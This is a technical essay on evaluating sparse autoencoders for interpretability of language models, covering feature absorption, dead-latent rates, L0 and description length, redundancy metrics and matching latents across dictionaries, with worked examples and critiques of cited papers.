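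Suppose an SAE has one latent for tokens that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should fire on "short". But if the SAE adds the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent, the general latent can stay silent on that word, which makes the code sparser and the reconstruction just as good. The general latent then means "starts with S, except for some words". A researcher who looks at the examples on which it fires would see only words starting with S and could easily miss the exceptions.

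To measure this, Karvonen and colleagues train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise a token's first letter from the model's activations. They then find the main latents that detect the same letter. A token shows absorption if the probe identifies the letter correctly, the main latents miss it, and another latent supplies a large enough share of the activation along the probe's direction (at least 40 per cent in the original version).

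In the first SAEBench results, from December 2024, ReLU SAEs, the oldest design, had less absorption than the others. For the March 2025 release, the team retrained the ReLU SAEs with a newer recipe from Anthropic, and they then had the highest absorption of all the designs. After inspecting the earlier SAEs, Karvonen and colleagues concluded that a high percentage of dead latents probably explained the low absorption.

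The explanation is plausible. A "starts with S" latent can lose the word "short" to absorption only if the SAE has a live latent for "short" or something similarly specific. If many of the specific latents are dead, fewer can absorb words from the general latent, and the SAE scores well because it has learned fewer distinctions. Karvonen and colleagues also found that absorption got worse with dictionary size in every design they had tested before Matryoshka SAEs, and an SAE with many dead latents is in effect a smaller one.

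Still, the retraining was not a controlled test of this explanation, because the new recipe may have changed more than the number of dead latents. The metric also seems to have changed, since the SAEBench paper describes a version that also detects partial absorption, and the December description doesn't mention this feature. A better test would compare the old and new SAEs with the same metric and the same number of live latents. Whatever the cause, the first ranking did not reflect an advantage of the ReLU design, because the same design came last after better training.

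### Death rates across models

Even with the same definition and training method, the share of dead latents depends heavily on the model. Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of the same size and sparsity on models of language, images, proteins and genomes, trying the same range of learning rates for each. The share of dead latents ranged from under 5 per cent to over 95 per cent. They could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, but on many protein and image models most latents died even with the best settings. Even within one protein model, ESM3, the share fell from over 80 per cent in early layers to under 20 per cent in later ones.

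Much of the difference comes from the average activation. At the start of training, the score that decides whether a latent with encoder direction $w$ fires on activation $x$ is

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation. The first term is the same for every input. If it is large and negative, no input can bring the score above zero, and the latent is dead before training begins. If it is large and positive, the latent may fire on everything and take a place in the top $k$ that another latent needed.

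Simon and colleagues measure the problem with $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, the length of the mean relative to the typical variation around it. For latents whose score never rises above zero, they derive an expected death rate at the start of training of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $N$ is the number of test examples. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, ranking them by $\gamma$ came close to ranking them by their initial death rates, with a rank correlation of 0.82 for this kind of death and 0.89 for latents that never reach the top $k$.

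With $\gamma = 10$, the length of the test matters little, as the formula gives a death rate of about 33 per cent for 100,000 examples and 30 per cent for 10 million. But a latent that fires once in a million examples has a 90 per cent chance of staying silent in the shorter test and almost no chance in the longer one. Simon and colleagues found that their death rates levelled off at around 100,000 examples, so a test of that length seems adequate for their SAEs, which had 8,192 latents. It may be too short for a dictionary of millions of latents, many of which could represent very rare features.

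If one paper reports a death rate of 5 per cent and another reports 50 per cent, the difference is therefore weak evidence about the methods, even if both papers use the same window. The second paper may have studied a harder model or an earlier layer. A report of no dead latents on GPT-2 is also weak evidence, because an ordinary TopK SAE can achieve the same result.

Differences this large also occur between language models. Kassem and colleagues' new crosscoder had 7.6 per cent dead latents on a Llama model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice and 64.2 per cent on a Qwen model with an implanted preference. A standard crosscoder with 200 active latents had 14.2 per cent on the Llama model and 8.3 per cent on the Qwen model, so which method had fewer dead latents depended on the model. Doubling the number of active latents in the standard crosscoder raised the rate from 14.2 to 30.8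 per cent on the Llama model but lowered it from 20.4 to 12.0 per cent on a Gemma model. A comparison therefore has to hold the model, layer and sparsity fixed, and results from one model can't show which method generally keeps more latents alive.

A fair comparison also has to give both methods the same remedies for dead latents. In *Explanations that Transfer*, an auxiliary loss cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216 in one configuration. If only the new method had used that loss, the reduction would have seemed to come from the method itself.

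The auxiliary loss, AuxK, does not always eliminate dead latents. In one ESM3 layer, about 25 per cent of latents were dead at the end of training with AuxK, compared with about 75 per cent without it. AuxK gives no signal to latents whose score is below zero on every input, so it can't directly revive those that the mean activation has silenced. Starting the SAE's bias at the centre of the activations, which removes the constant term from the score, kept the share of dead latents near zero.

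Centring also produced a more useful dictionary. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 captured 73. Rescaling each activation before training reduced the death rate to about 20 per cent, but captured fewer concepts than using untreated activations. A lower death rate does not guarantee a better dictionary, because live latents can represent nothing useful or duplicate one another.

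## Sparsity: what a count of active latents leaves out

L0 is the average number of latents active per token, and it doesn't measure how much information each one carries. In an ordinary SAE, an active latent also has an activation strength, and its exact value can hold information that no description of the latent mentions.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested what happens without activation strengths, when each latent is only on or off, in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*. They were concerned that many latents make sense only when they fire strongly. One latent fired inside Python documentation strings when its activation was in the top 70% of its range, but on many kinds of unrelated text when its activation was lower.

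Their binary design keeps the $k$ highest-scoring latents on each token, as TopK does, and then replaces every positive value with 1. They compared it with continuous TopK mainly on transcoders for SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, with $k$ between 16 and 128 and three training runs per setting. To score a latent, they had a language model write a description from 40 passages in which the latent fired, then use the description to sort 50 passages in which it fired from 50 random ones in which it did not. The score, F1, is high only if there are few false alarms and few misses.

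When every latent counted equally, the binary latents matched or beat the continuous ones in all four layers tested and at every $k$. When Quirke and colleagues weighted the latents by how often they fire, the binary ones often scored lower. The difference came from latents that fire almost constantly. In layer 9, one binary latent fired on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous latent fired on more than a tenth. The latents that fired most often also tended to have poor descriptions. Quirke and colleagues hypothesize that information once held in weak activations had moved into these latents.

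The binary design also had higher reconstruction error and did more damage to the model's predictions. But after fine-tuning, it did better in three of the four layers on one test, which involved classifiers that used only a few latents. Quirke and colleagues still concluded that they "cannot recommend binary sparse coders for most purposes".

### Two averages for two questions

If latent $i$ has score $F_i$ and fires on a share $p_i$ of tokens, the two averages over a dictionary of $D$ latents are

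$$\text{unweighted} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_i F_i, \qquad \text{weighted} = \frac{\sum_i p_i F_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

The firing rates add up to L0, so the weighted average divides by L0. The unweighted average is the expected score of a latent picked uniformly at random from the dictionary, while the weighted average is the expected score when each latent is picked with probability proportional to how often it fires on real text.

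Suppose a binary dictionary has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 32, and 40 of the latents fire on half of all tokens. These 40 are about 0.24% of the dictionary but supply 20 of the 32 active latents on an average token. If they score 0.5 and the rest score 0.9, the unweighted average is 0.90, and the average weighted by firing frequency is 0.65. A continuous dictionary in which every latent scores 0.8 would rank below the binary one on the unweighted average but above it on the weighted average.

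The unweighted average is more useful for finding a rare concept in a dictionary, because the weighted average nearly ignores rare latents. Someone explaining why a model produced a particular output will often encounter latents that fire frequently, so the weighted average is more relevant. An experiment by Quirke and colleagues supports this second use. They sorted the binary latents of one layer by score into groups with about the same total number of firings, then switched off one group at a time. Nearly all the groups had about the same effect on the model's loss, except for two with very high scores. The number of firings was therefore a fair guide to a group's effect on the loss.

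A latent that fires often is not necessarily defective, though. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that dense latents, which it defines as those that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens, are features rather than defects. A low score may only mean that a short description cannot capture what the latent does. Binary codes also do not always produce more of these latents. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) found fewer constantly active latents in its own binary design than in an SAE, but it measured activity in the binary design with a separate "burstiness" score, which may explain some of the difference.

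The weighted average is also hard to estimate from a sample. Quirke and colleagues scored 100 latents per layer. In the example above, a random sample of 100 would miss all 40 busy latents 78 per cent of the time, giving a weighted score of about 0.90. A sample that included one of them would give about 0.55, because that latent would have 87 per cent of the weight. Neither is close to the true 0.65, so the result needs support from many layers and training runs.

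This matters for the one result that goes against the paper's conclusion. On the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, binary latents scored higher than continuous ones under both weightings, with fuzzing scores (for judging single highlighted tokens) of 0.88 versus 0.78 unweighted and 0.80 versus 0.66 weighted. But this was a single training run, and the continuous baseline looks weak. When the task was to judge whole passages, the continuous latents averaged an F1 of 0.67, the same score as answering "fires" every time on a test with equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages.

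### Equal L0, unequal information

The number of bits needed to record which latents are active, and how strongly, shows how much L0 leaves out. Choosing 64 active latents from a dictionary of 16,384 takes

$$\log_2 \binom{16384}{64} \approx 600 \text{ bits}.$$

With L0 fixed at 64, specifying which latents are active takes about 600 bits for a dictionary of 16,384 latents and about 728 bits for one of 65,536. Giving each active latent an 8-bit strength adds 512 bits, for a total of about 1,112 with the smaller dictionary.

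A binary code with the smaller dictionary could use about 133 active latents for the same 1,112 bits. Comparing binary and continuous codes at equal $k$, as Quirke and colleagues did, therefore gives the continuous code nearly twice the information, which partly explains its lower reconstruction error.

Even two binary codes with the same L0 and dictionary size can need different numbers of bits per token. Recording whether a latent is active takes one bit per token if the latent fires half the time, which works out to two bits per firing. A latent that fires once in a thousand tokens takes about 11 bits per firing, because each firing is more surprising. In the example with 40 busy latents, recording which latents are active on a token takes at most about 182 bits. If all 16,384 latents fired equally often, L0 would still be 32, but the limit would be about 334 bits.

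### Description length as a common currency

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose comparing SAEs by these bits. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend in two parts: the values of the latents for every token, and the decoder that turns these values back into activations. The description length is the number of bits in the whole message. The friend needs the decoder only once, so for a large dataset nearly all the bits go on the latents. Ayonrinde and colleagues bound the cost of one token's latents by

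$$\text{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D),$$

where $B$ is the number of bits per strength. Lowering L0 shortens the message, but a sparser SAE usually needs a larger dictionary to reach the same error, which makes each latent more expensive to name.

For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7-bit strengths, the bound is 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but its own formula gives about 2,006. The printed figure seems to come from multiplying by the precision instead of adding it. With the corrected figure, the ordinary SAE still has the shortest message, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison also favours the SAE by allowing it some error, since it explains 93 per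 cent of the variance while the other two lose nothing.

To apply the method, researchers set an allowed error, train several SAEs that meet it, round the strengths as coarsely as the error permits, and choose the SAE with the shortest description. On images of handwritten digits, the SAE chosen this way had latents that looked like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had latents resembling whole digits, and denser ones had latents for small fragments.

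Description length and L0 can also rank two SAEs differently. Suppose two unrelated properties are each present half the time. An SAE with one latent for each has an L0 of 1 and a description length of 2 bits. An SAE with three latents, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both", makes the same reconstructions with an L0 of 0.75, but takes 2.43 bits if each latent is encoded separately. The second SAE scores better on L0, although its third latent adds no new concept. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that splitting two latents into three in this way always lowers L0, but shortens the description only when the two properties occur together often enough.

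Description length also depends on free choices about the precision, the encoding, the allowed error, and whether to measure that error in the reconstruction or in the model's predictions. The bound above encodes each active latent separately, at 14 bits each for a dictionary of 16,384, so 64 of them take 896 bits instead of 600. The extra bits encode the order of the latents, which is not needed. The bound also leaves out the decoder, and this omission favours wide dictionaries when the dataset is small.

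Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method can't choose an L0 for a dictionary of a given size, because it only compares SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error. A fair test of binary codes against continuous ones would also require nearly equal error, which binary codes would need more active latents or a larger dictionary to reach. A short description can also be hard to understand, as in the example above, where the busy latents shorten the message but make the dictionary harder to interpret.

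### How a design arrives at its L0

TopK comes closest to setting the number of active latents exactly, but $k$ can still be a maximum. In the version that Li describes, only positive scores count, so a token with fewer than $k$ positive scores has fewer than $k$ active latents. BatchTopK fixes only the average number per token, and ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs control L0 indirectly, through a penalty.

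*ClasSAE* (2026) closely matched three methods to a target L0 of 380, with 380.0 for TopK, 381.1 for BatchTopK and 383.3 for JumpReLU, but its standard SAE had an L0 of only 345.9. The standard SAE explained 90 per cent of the variance, against 97 to 99 per cent for the others. Some of that gap may be because it had 9 per cent fewer active latents.

A mismatch in L0 matters less when it favours the method that loses. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, the new design had more active latents than TopK on Pythia-70M (an L0 of 18.2 against 16.0) but explained less of the variance (63 per cent against 68). Matching L0 would probably have widened TopK's lead.

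The count also depends on whether very small activations are included. ReLU values can lie anywhere above zero, so a ReLU SAE may have many active latents that contribute almost nothing. Li disabled one latent at a time and recorded the change in the next layer's SAE. On a pair of ReLU SAEs, at least one latent in the next layer switched on or off in 69 per cent of cases, but in those cases the latents that switched accounted for only 5 per cent of the change. On pairs of TopK SAEs, the latents that switched accounted for 73 to 84 per cent.

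Ignoring values below a small cutoff can therefore lower the L0 of a ReLU SAE considerably. It should hardly affect a JumpReLU SAE, whose nonzero values start at each latent's threshold, and it leaves a binary code unchanged if the cutoff is below 1. Using the same cutoff for every latent also makes sense only if all dictionary directions have the same length. Quirke and colleagues did not impose this constraint on their transcoders, and in a continuous transcoder without it, a small value on a long direction can matter more than a large value on a short one. Cross-layer transcoders write to several layers, so a latent could be counted once or once per layer.

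### The wrong L0 produces the wrong latents

All of this treats L0 as a free choice, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that each dictionary has a correct L0, and that setting it too low forces latents to mix features. Their proof starts with two features at right angles, each with a strength of 1 whenever it is present. The first is present alone on 40 per cent of tokens, both are present on another 40 per cent, and neither is present on the remaining 20 per cent. The SAE can use only one latent per token.

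A latent that represents the first feature correctly misses the second whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.4. A latent that mixes the two in proportions of 0.6 to 0.4 makes a small error in both situations and averages 0.15. Training on reconstruction error therefore favours the mixed latent. The proof extends to any number of features at right angles: when $k$ is too low, moving even a correct dictionary towards mixed latents lowers its error.

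Setting L0 slightly too low is enough to make an SAE's latents mix features. In a model with five features, of which two were present on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. One feature tended to occur with the other four, and the latents for those four each picked up part of it. When they reversed the correlation, those latents picked up a negative amount of it instead. An L0 above the true value also caused mixing, but left many latents correct.

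Comparing two methods at the same L0 can therefore favour either of them. In the larger artificial model with 50 features, the correct L0 is 11 for a dictionary of 50 latents. It is about 7.6 for a dictionary of 25 latents, which can represent only the more common features. Comparing the two at 11 favours the larger dictionary, and comparing them at 7.6 favours the smaller one.

The choice of L0 can also affect which SAE design appears better on a real model. On a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs behaved similarly at low L0, but at high L0, classifiers using a few latents worked much better with JumpReLU than with BatchTopK.

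It is less certain how far the argument applies to language models. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, such classifiers worked best at an L0 of around 200, whereas most published SAEs have an L0 below 100. The similarity between dictionary directions indicated roughly the same value, though on one Gemma layer its minimum was too broad to identify a precise L0. But the classifiers only test concepts that people have labelled, and the best L0 for those may not be the best for other concepts. There may also be no single correct L0, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that at an L0 of 750, some latents fired too often while others still fired too rarely.

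### Whether a whole curve solves the problem

Researchers can avoid choosing one L0 by training each method at many values and comparing the curves. This deals with small mismatches and shows whether the curves cross, but it doesn't help if the whole range is too low. In the model with 50 features, the correct dictionary has a higher error than the trained one at every L0 below 11, so researchers who tested only values from 1 to 10 would reject it at every point. If the right value for a layer of Gemma is around 200, almost all of SAEBench's suggested range of 20 to 200 is below it, where the same thing can happen.

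A curve can also mislead because it measures reconstruction rather than feature recovery. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained L1 and TopK SAEs on activations from a small artificial network with known features. TopK had lower error at every L0 tested, by about a factor of ten at L0 values between 9 and 13. Yet the share of true features recovered fell in a similar way for both designs as L0 rose, so TopK's lower error did not correspond to a similar gain in finding features.

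The gap can be more extreme. In one artificial setting in *Beyond SAEs* (2026), three SAEs had an L0 between 60 and 63 and an $R^2$ between 0.41 and 0.47:

| SAE | L0 | $R^2$ | Match with the true features (MCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 63 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| TopK | 60 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Matching Pursuit | 60 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

The Matching Pursuit SAE, which selects latents one at a time to explain what the earlier ones missed, had the best reconstruction but the worst match to the true features. *SynthSAEBench* found the same weakness on different artificial data, where these SAEs improved their reconstructions by exploiting the overlap between features without learning the features themselves.

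Two dictionaries with identical curves can still preserve different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this with two reconstructions of the same two-dimensional data. One has an error in the first coordinate, and the other has an equal error in the second. Both have an L0 of 1 and the same total error, but which is better depends on which coordinate someone wants to read.

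The choice of horizontal axis also affects the comparison when methods encode different amounts of information per latent. With a dictionary of 16,384 latents, a continuous code with 8-bit strengths at an L0 of 64 and a binary code at an L0 of 133 would share a position on an axis measured in bits, but they are far apart on an L0 axis. Moving the binary curve by that much could change which method is ahead.

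Some methods produce only a narrow range of L0 values, which leaves little of a curve to compare. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial model, JumpReLU SAEs stayed close to the correct L0 over a wide range of penalty weights, so comparing them at a lower L0 would mean pushing them away from the value at which they work best. If researchers plot a downstream score against L0, such as the accuracy of classifiers that read a few latents, they can judge each method at its own peak, provided that they choose the peak on one set of tasks and report the score on another.

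## Redundancy: similar directions or similar firing

A dictionary can have a low L0 and no dead latents but still contain many redundant latents. To find these, researchers compare either the directions that latents write or the tokens on which they fire, and the two comparisons can give opposite results. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that even in SAEs with perfect reconstruction, two latents can share a direction but never fire together, or always fire together but have orthogonal directions.

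### Comparing directions

The usual starting point is the decoder cosine of two latents with directions $d_i$ and $d_j$:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}.$$

It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Two common scores for a whole dictionary of $m$ latents are

$$\text{pair rate} = \frac{\#\{i<j : c_{ij} \ge 0.7\}}{m(m-1)/2}, \qquad \text{neighbour share} = \frac{\#\{i : \max_{j \ne i} c_{ij} > 0.9\}}{m}.$$

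Riteng Zhang and Xiaoqian Wang count pairs above 0.7 in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, a study of more than 600 SAEs. In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) use the neighbour share to compare SAEs that they divide into several smaller networks.

Width affects the two scores differently. If every latent has exactly one near-copy, the neighbour share is 100 per cent at any width, but the pair rate falls from 0.024 per cent with 4,096 latents to 0.0015 per cent with 65,536. If instead any two latents have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being similar, the pair rate stays the same, while the neighbour share rises from 4 to 48 per cent because each latent has more possible neighbours.

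Clusters of similar latents also affect the neighbour share and the pair count differently. A thousand near-identical latents add 1,000 to the number of latents counted in the neighbour share, but 499,500 to the number of pairs. In one group of ReLU SAEs on a small story-writing model, Zhang and Wang found 1.33 million similar pairs among the most heavily used latents, but only 28.6 per cent of those latents belonged to any pair.

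A third score, the average cosine over all pairs, hardly measures duplication at all. For directions of length one, it equals

$$\bar{c} = \frac{m\lVert \bar{d}\rVert^2 - 1}{m-1},$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average direction. If every latent had an exact copy but the directions pointed evenly all round, $\bar{d}$ would be zero and the score would be almost zero too. A high average means that the latents share a common component.

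Some similarity also arises by chance. Among $m$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the one closest to a given latent has a cosine of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}}.$$

Among 65,536 random directions in 512 dimensions, the largest cosine between one direction and any other is expected to be about 0.21. Reducing the dictionary to 4,096 latents lowers this only to 0.18, while keeping its original size and doubling the dimension lowers it to 0.15. Chance therefore can't explain cosines above 0.7 in dictionaries like these, but it does raise any score that averages each latent's largest cosine, particularly for models whose activations have few dimensions.

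### Comparing firing

If $S_i$ is the set of tokens on which latent $i$ fires, the Jaccard index of two latents is the number of tokens they share divided by the number on which at least one fires:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i \cup S_j|}.$$

This formula does not include the activation's dimension, but dictionary width affects the result indirectly. At a fixed L0, a wider dictionary has a lower average firing rate, and two unrelated latents that each fire at a low rate $p$ have an expected index of about $p/2$. The index also cannot reach 1 when two latents fire at different rates. If one latent fires 100 times, always on tokens where another fires 10,000 times, the index is 0.01 even though the first never fires without the second. Researchers can detect such cases by computing containment, the share of each latent's firings that occur on tokens where the other also fires.

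Encoder cosine, the cosine similarity between two latents' encoder rows, is an indirect measure of how similarly they fire. Latents with similar rows tend to fire on the same tokens, though different biases or top-$k$ selection can make them fire on different ones. The cosine similarity expected by chance is the same for random encoder rows as for random decoder directions.

### The case for the decoder

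Zhang and Wang argue that redundancy should mean similar decoder directions, because the decoder determines what a latent adds to the reconstruction, while the encoder determines only when the latent adds it. They note that activations cluster around a mean direction. A latent whose encoder row is close to that direction would fire on almost everything, so most encoder rows end up nearly perpendicular to it and don't reliably point towards the concept the latent represents. This is a tendency of trained SAEs and not a necessity, because a strongly negative bias could also stop such a latent from firing so often.

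They add that sparsity already discourages duplicate encoders. If two latents fire on the same tokens with the same strength, one latent can replace both, with an identical reconstruction and one fewer active latent. But this merger does not lower an L1 penalty when the two directions are also identical, because the single latent then needs twice the strength.

One test of whether latents with similar directions have similar meanings used a language model to describe the latents, then compared the descriptions for 95,206 pairs from 136 SAEs. Pairs with more similar directions tended to have more similar descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.42. The correlation was positive in 130 of the 136 SAEs. This supports decoder cosine as a rough guide to similarity in meaning, although many individual pairs must depart from the trend.

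Their firing data show how rough it is. They matched pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to pairs from the same SAE that had a cosine below 0.3 and similar firing counts:

| Firing pattern | Cosine of at least 0.7 | Cosine below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate: each covers at least 80% of the other's firings | 27.4% | 2.1% |
| Nested: one fires mostly where the other does, but not the reverse | 16.1% | 1.2% |
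| Separate: very little overlap | 21.6% | 80.0% |
| Partial overlap | 34.9% | 16.7% |

Duplicate firing is about 13 times as common among pairs of latents with similar directions, but most of these pairs still don't fire as duplicates. In the full set of similar pairs, before matching, 29.9 per cent did. That rate is low if similar direction is used to measure duplication, but too high to support the idea that sparsity removes latents with the same firing pattern.

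### One pair, two verdicts

A TopK SAE with 65,536 latents on Pythia-160M has one latent that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder cosine is 0.74 and their encoder cosine is 0.21. In a sample of text, the first fired on 316 tokens and the second on 57. They both fired on 7 of these tokens, so their Jaccard index is 7/366, or 0.019.

The pair is redundant if the test is a decoder cosine above 0.7, but not if the threshold is 0.9 or the test is firing overlap. The overlap index is low partly because the two latents fired unequal numbers of times, which meant it could not exceed 57/316, or 0.18. However, the second latent shared only 12 per cent of its firings with the first, so the pair is not redundant by containment either.

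Zhang and Wang then tested whether the directions have similar effects. They took 18 prompts on which neither latent was active, such as "The committee's primary", and added each direction to the activation at the last token. Both additions made "aim" more likely as the next word, raising its logit by 0.56 and 0.61 on average. These increases were about 0.47 larger than those from control directions. The result is limited to one word, which they had found by exploration before settling on the prompts.

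A different causal test would probably rate the two latents as dissimilar. Suvorikova and colleagues define causal similarity by switching off each latent wherever it fires and comparing the changes in the model's output on the same tokens. Two latents that never fire together therefore have a similarity of zero, even if their directions are identical. This test measures the latents' effects on real text, whereas adding their directions by hand shows the effects they would have if they fired.

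In what Zhang and Wang call feature sharding, several latents write nearly the same direction, and each covers different contexts. The usual checks can miss it. Suppose a latent for colour fires on 1 per cent of tokens, and training replaces it with ten latents that have the same direction and each fire on a different tenth of those tokens. Every mention of colour still activates one latent, so L0 and the reconstruction are unchanged. All ten latents fire regularly, so none is dead, and the dictionary has nine more live latents but no new direction. Someone tracing the model's use of colour would find ten latents, each apparently about colour in a particular context.

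Clear cases of sharding seem to be uncommon. Zhang and Wang looked for pairs of latents that had similar decoders and dissimilar encoders and rarely fired together. Only 2.6 to 3.8 per cent of the pairs with similar decoders met the other two criteria, depending on L0. Sharding also differs from feature absorption, where one latent may fire mostly when the other does.

### Redundancy among the most active latents

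A plain pair rate treats a pair of rarely used latents like a pair that fires constantly. Zhang and Wang instead rank latents by dominance, their average share of the total activation on a token:

$$\bar{\rho}_i = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{|z_i(x)|}{\sum_j |z_j(x)|}\right].$$

The ranking is used because activation is very unevenly distributed. In the median SAE, which has thousands of latents, the ten that fire most often supply 7.8 per cent of the activation on a token. A misleading description of one of these distorts far more explanations than a misleading description of one that rarely fires. Dominance measures only a latent's share of activation, and a latent with a large share may not have a large effect on the model's predictions.

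They divided each dictionary into quarters by dominance and counted how many similar pairs each latent belonged to. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter belonged to 1.64 times as many pairs as the average active latent. If that quarter contained exactly 25 per cent of the active latents, it would account for 41 per cent of the pair memberships, about twice as many per latent as in the other three quarters. The ratio was above 1 in 71.5 per cent of SAEs.

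The result also depends on which latents count as active. Zhang and Wang removed any latent that did not fire in a sample of about 12,000 tokens. This rule would remove a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens 88 per cent of the time. Independent random starts can't produce many pairs with a cosine above 0.7, because in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, the closest of 65,536 random directions to a given direction has a cosine of only about 0.17. This counts against part of Zhang and Wang's justification, in which they suggest that dead latents keep nearly random starting directions that can match by accident. Something in training probably brought these latents together, and some may be real duplicates that fire rarely.

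The exclusion matters considerably. In a related count of pairs within the same quarter, the most dominant quarter had the largest number of similar pairs in 72 to 83 per cent of SAEs with the exclusion and 45 to 67 per cent without it, depending on the cosine threshold. The concentration among dominant latents looks real, but its measured size depends partly on a short test for dead latents.

### Is the multi-expert SAE less redundant?

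The Switch SAE saves computation by dividing its dictionary among small networks called experts and sending each token to one of them. This encourages duplicate latents, because one expert cannot use another's. If several experts receive text about sport, each needs its own latent for sport. Xu and colleagues propose the Scale SAE, which activates two or more experts per token and picks the strongest latents across them. They report 99 per cent less redundancy than in existing designs of this kind.

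They measured the neighbour share at a cosine of 0.9, on SAEs trained on a middle layer of GPT-2. The main Scale and Switch models both have 24,576 latents, so width does not favour either. But the threshold is strict. Two latents at 0.91 count as redundant but two at 0.89 do not, so a small change in many cosines could change the score a lot. The pair for "the" and "whose" would not count.

The paper does not state whether the cosine is between encoder or decoder directions, which matters because Feature Scaling, the Scale SAE's other new component, changes the encoder. It splits each encoder row into the average row of its expert and a deviation from that average, then enlarges the deviation by a learned factor. Suppose two rows are $(1,\ 0.3,\ 0)$ and $(1,\ 0,\ 0.3)$, where the first coordinate is the shared average. Their cosine is 0.92. Doubling the deviations lowers it to 0.74 and removes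 both latents from the count, though their decoders may not have changed. If the score uses the scaled encoder rows, some of the improvement could come from the scaling alone.

Xu and colleagues treat high similarity between experts as redundancy, but high similarity within an expert as a sign of "strong internal coherence". When they examined the word "apples", they found two latents in the same expert that stood for Apple's products and fired on that word.

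Firing overlap would give the opposite ranking for copies in different experts. In a Switch SAE, two such latents can never fire on the same token, so their Jaccard index is zero even if they are identical. In a Scale SAE they can fire together, so the index can be zero or higher. A fairer test would run every expert on every token and check which latents fire together.

The paper does include a score based on firing, but it doesn't compare latents with one another. It takes pairs of tokens and averages the share of active latents that they have in common. If each token activates $K$ latents and latent $i$ fires on a share $p_i$ of a large number of tokens, this average is approximately

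$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_i p_i^2.$$

The score therefore depends only on how often each latent fires. Replacing one latent with two copies that each fire on half of its tokens halves that latent's contribution, so duplication improves the score. This explains why the single-expert model looked diverse, a result that Xu and colleagues call "misleading". Yet they count a fall in the score as an improvement for the multi-expert models and a rise as an improvement for the single-expert one.

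Activating several experts plausibly reduces copying, since it removes one reason for it. The headline claim is broader than the evidence, which indicates only that fewer latents have a nearly identical neighbour at one strict threshold.

### Matching latents between dictionaries

The measures used to find duplicates within one dictionary can also compare two dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoders and once using the decoders. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 per cent of latents were shared between SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M,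 and 30 per cent between SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B.

Redundancy could lower these figures. If one SAE has a single latent for colour and the other has ten, one-to-one matching leaves nine without a good match. Allowing several latents to share a match would remove this penalty, but Paulo and Belrose found that it barely changed the shared fraction. Such duplicates are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement. The shared fraction also fell as they widened the dictionaries, so it can't be compared across widths.

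Suvorikova and colleagues allow partial matches by using optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Each latent gets a weight proportional to its average squared activation. A plan $P$ then divides the weight of every latent in the first dictionary among latents in the second, and the distance between the dictionaries is

$$D = \sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\,C_{jk}, \qquad C_{jk} = 2 - 2r_{jk}.$$

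$r_{jk}$ is the average product of the two latents' activations on the same text, divided by the product of their root-mean-square activations. $C_{jk}$ is 0 if the latents always fire in proportion and 2 if they never fire together. Decoder cosine can replace $r_{jk}$, but this changes the result for split latents. Suppose ten latents have the same decoder direction as another latent and divide its activity equally, with only one firing at a time. Then $C_{jk}$ for each match is 1.37 when computed from activations and 0 when computed from decoder cosine.

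Matches can also be lopsided, which a yes-or-no match would hide. Two SAEs trained on the same small model each had a latent whose top words were "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sent 98.75 per cent of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76 per cent of the second latent's weight.

The distance depends on the text and on the weighting. Across three larger models, latents with about 10 per cent of the squared activation accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the distance, so much of the disagreement was among latents that contribute little to the reconstruction. The method also adds a penalty that spreads out the matches, so even an SAE compared with itself has a distance above zero. A raw distance is hard to interpret without this self-distance as a baseline.

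### When similar latents are distinct concepts

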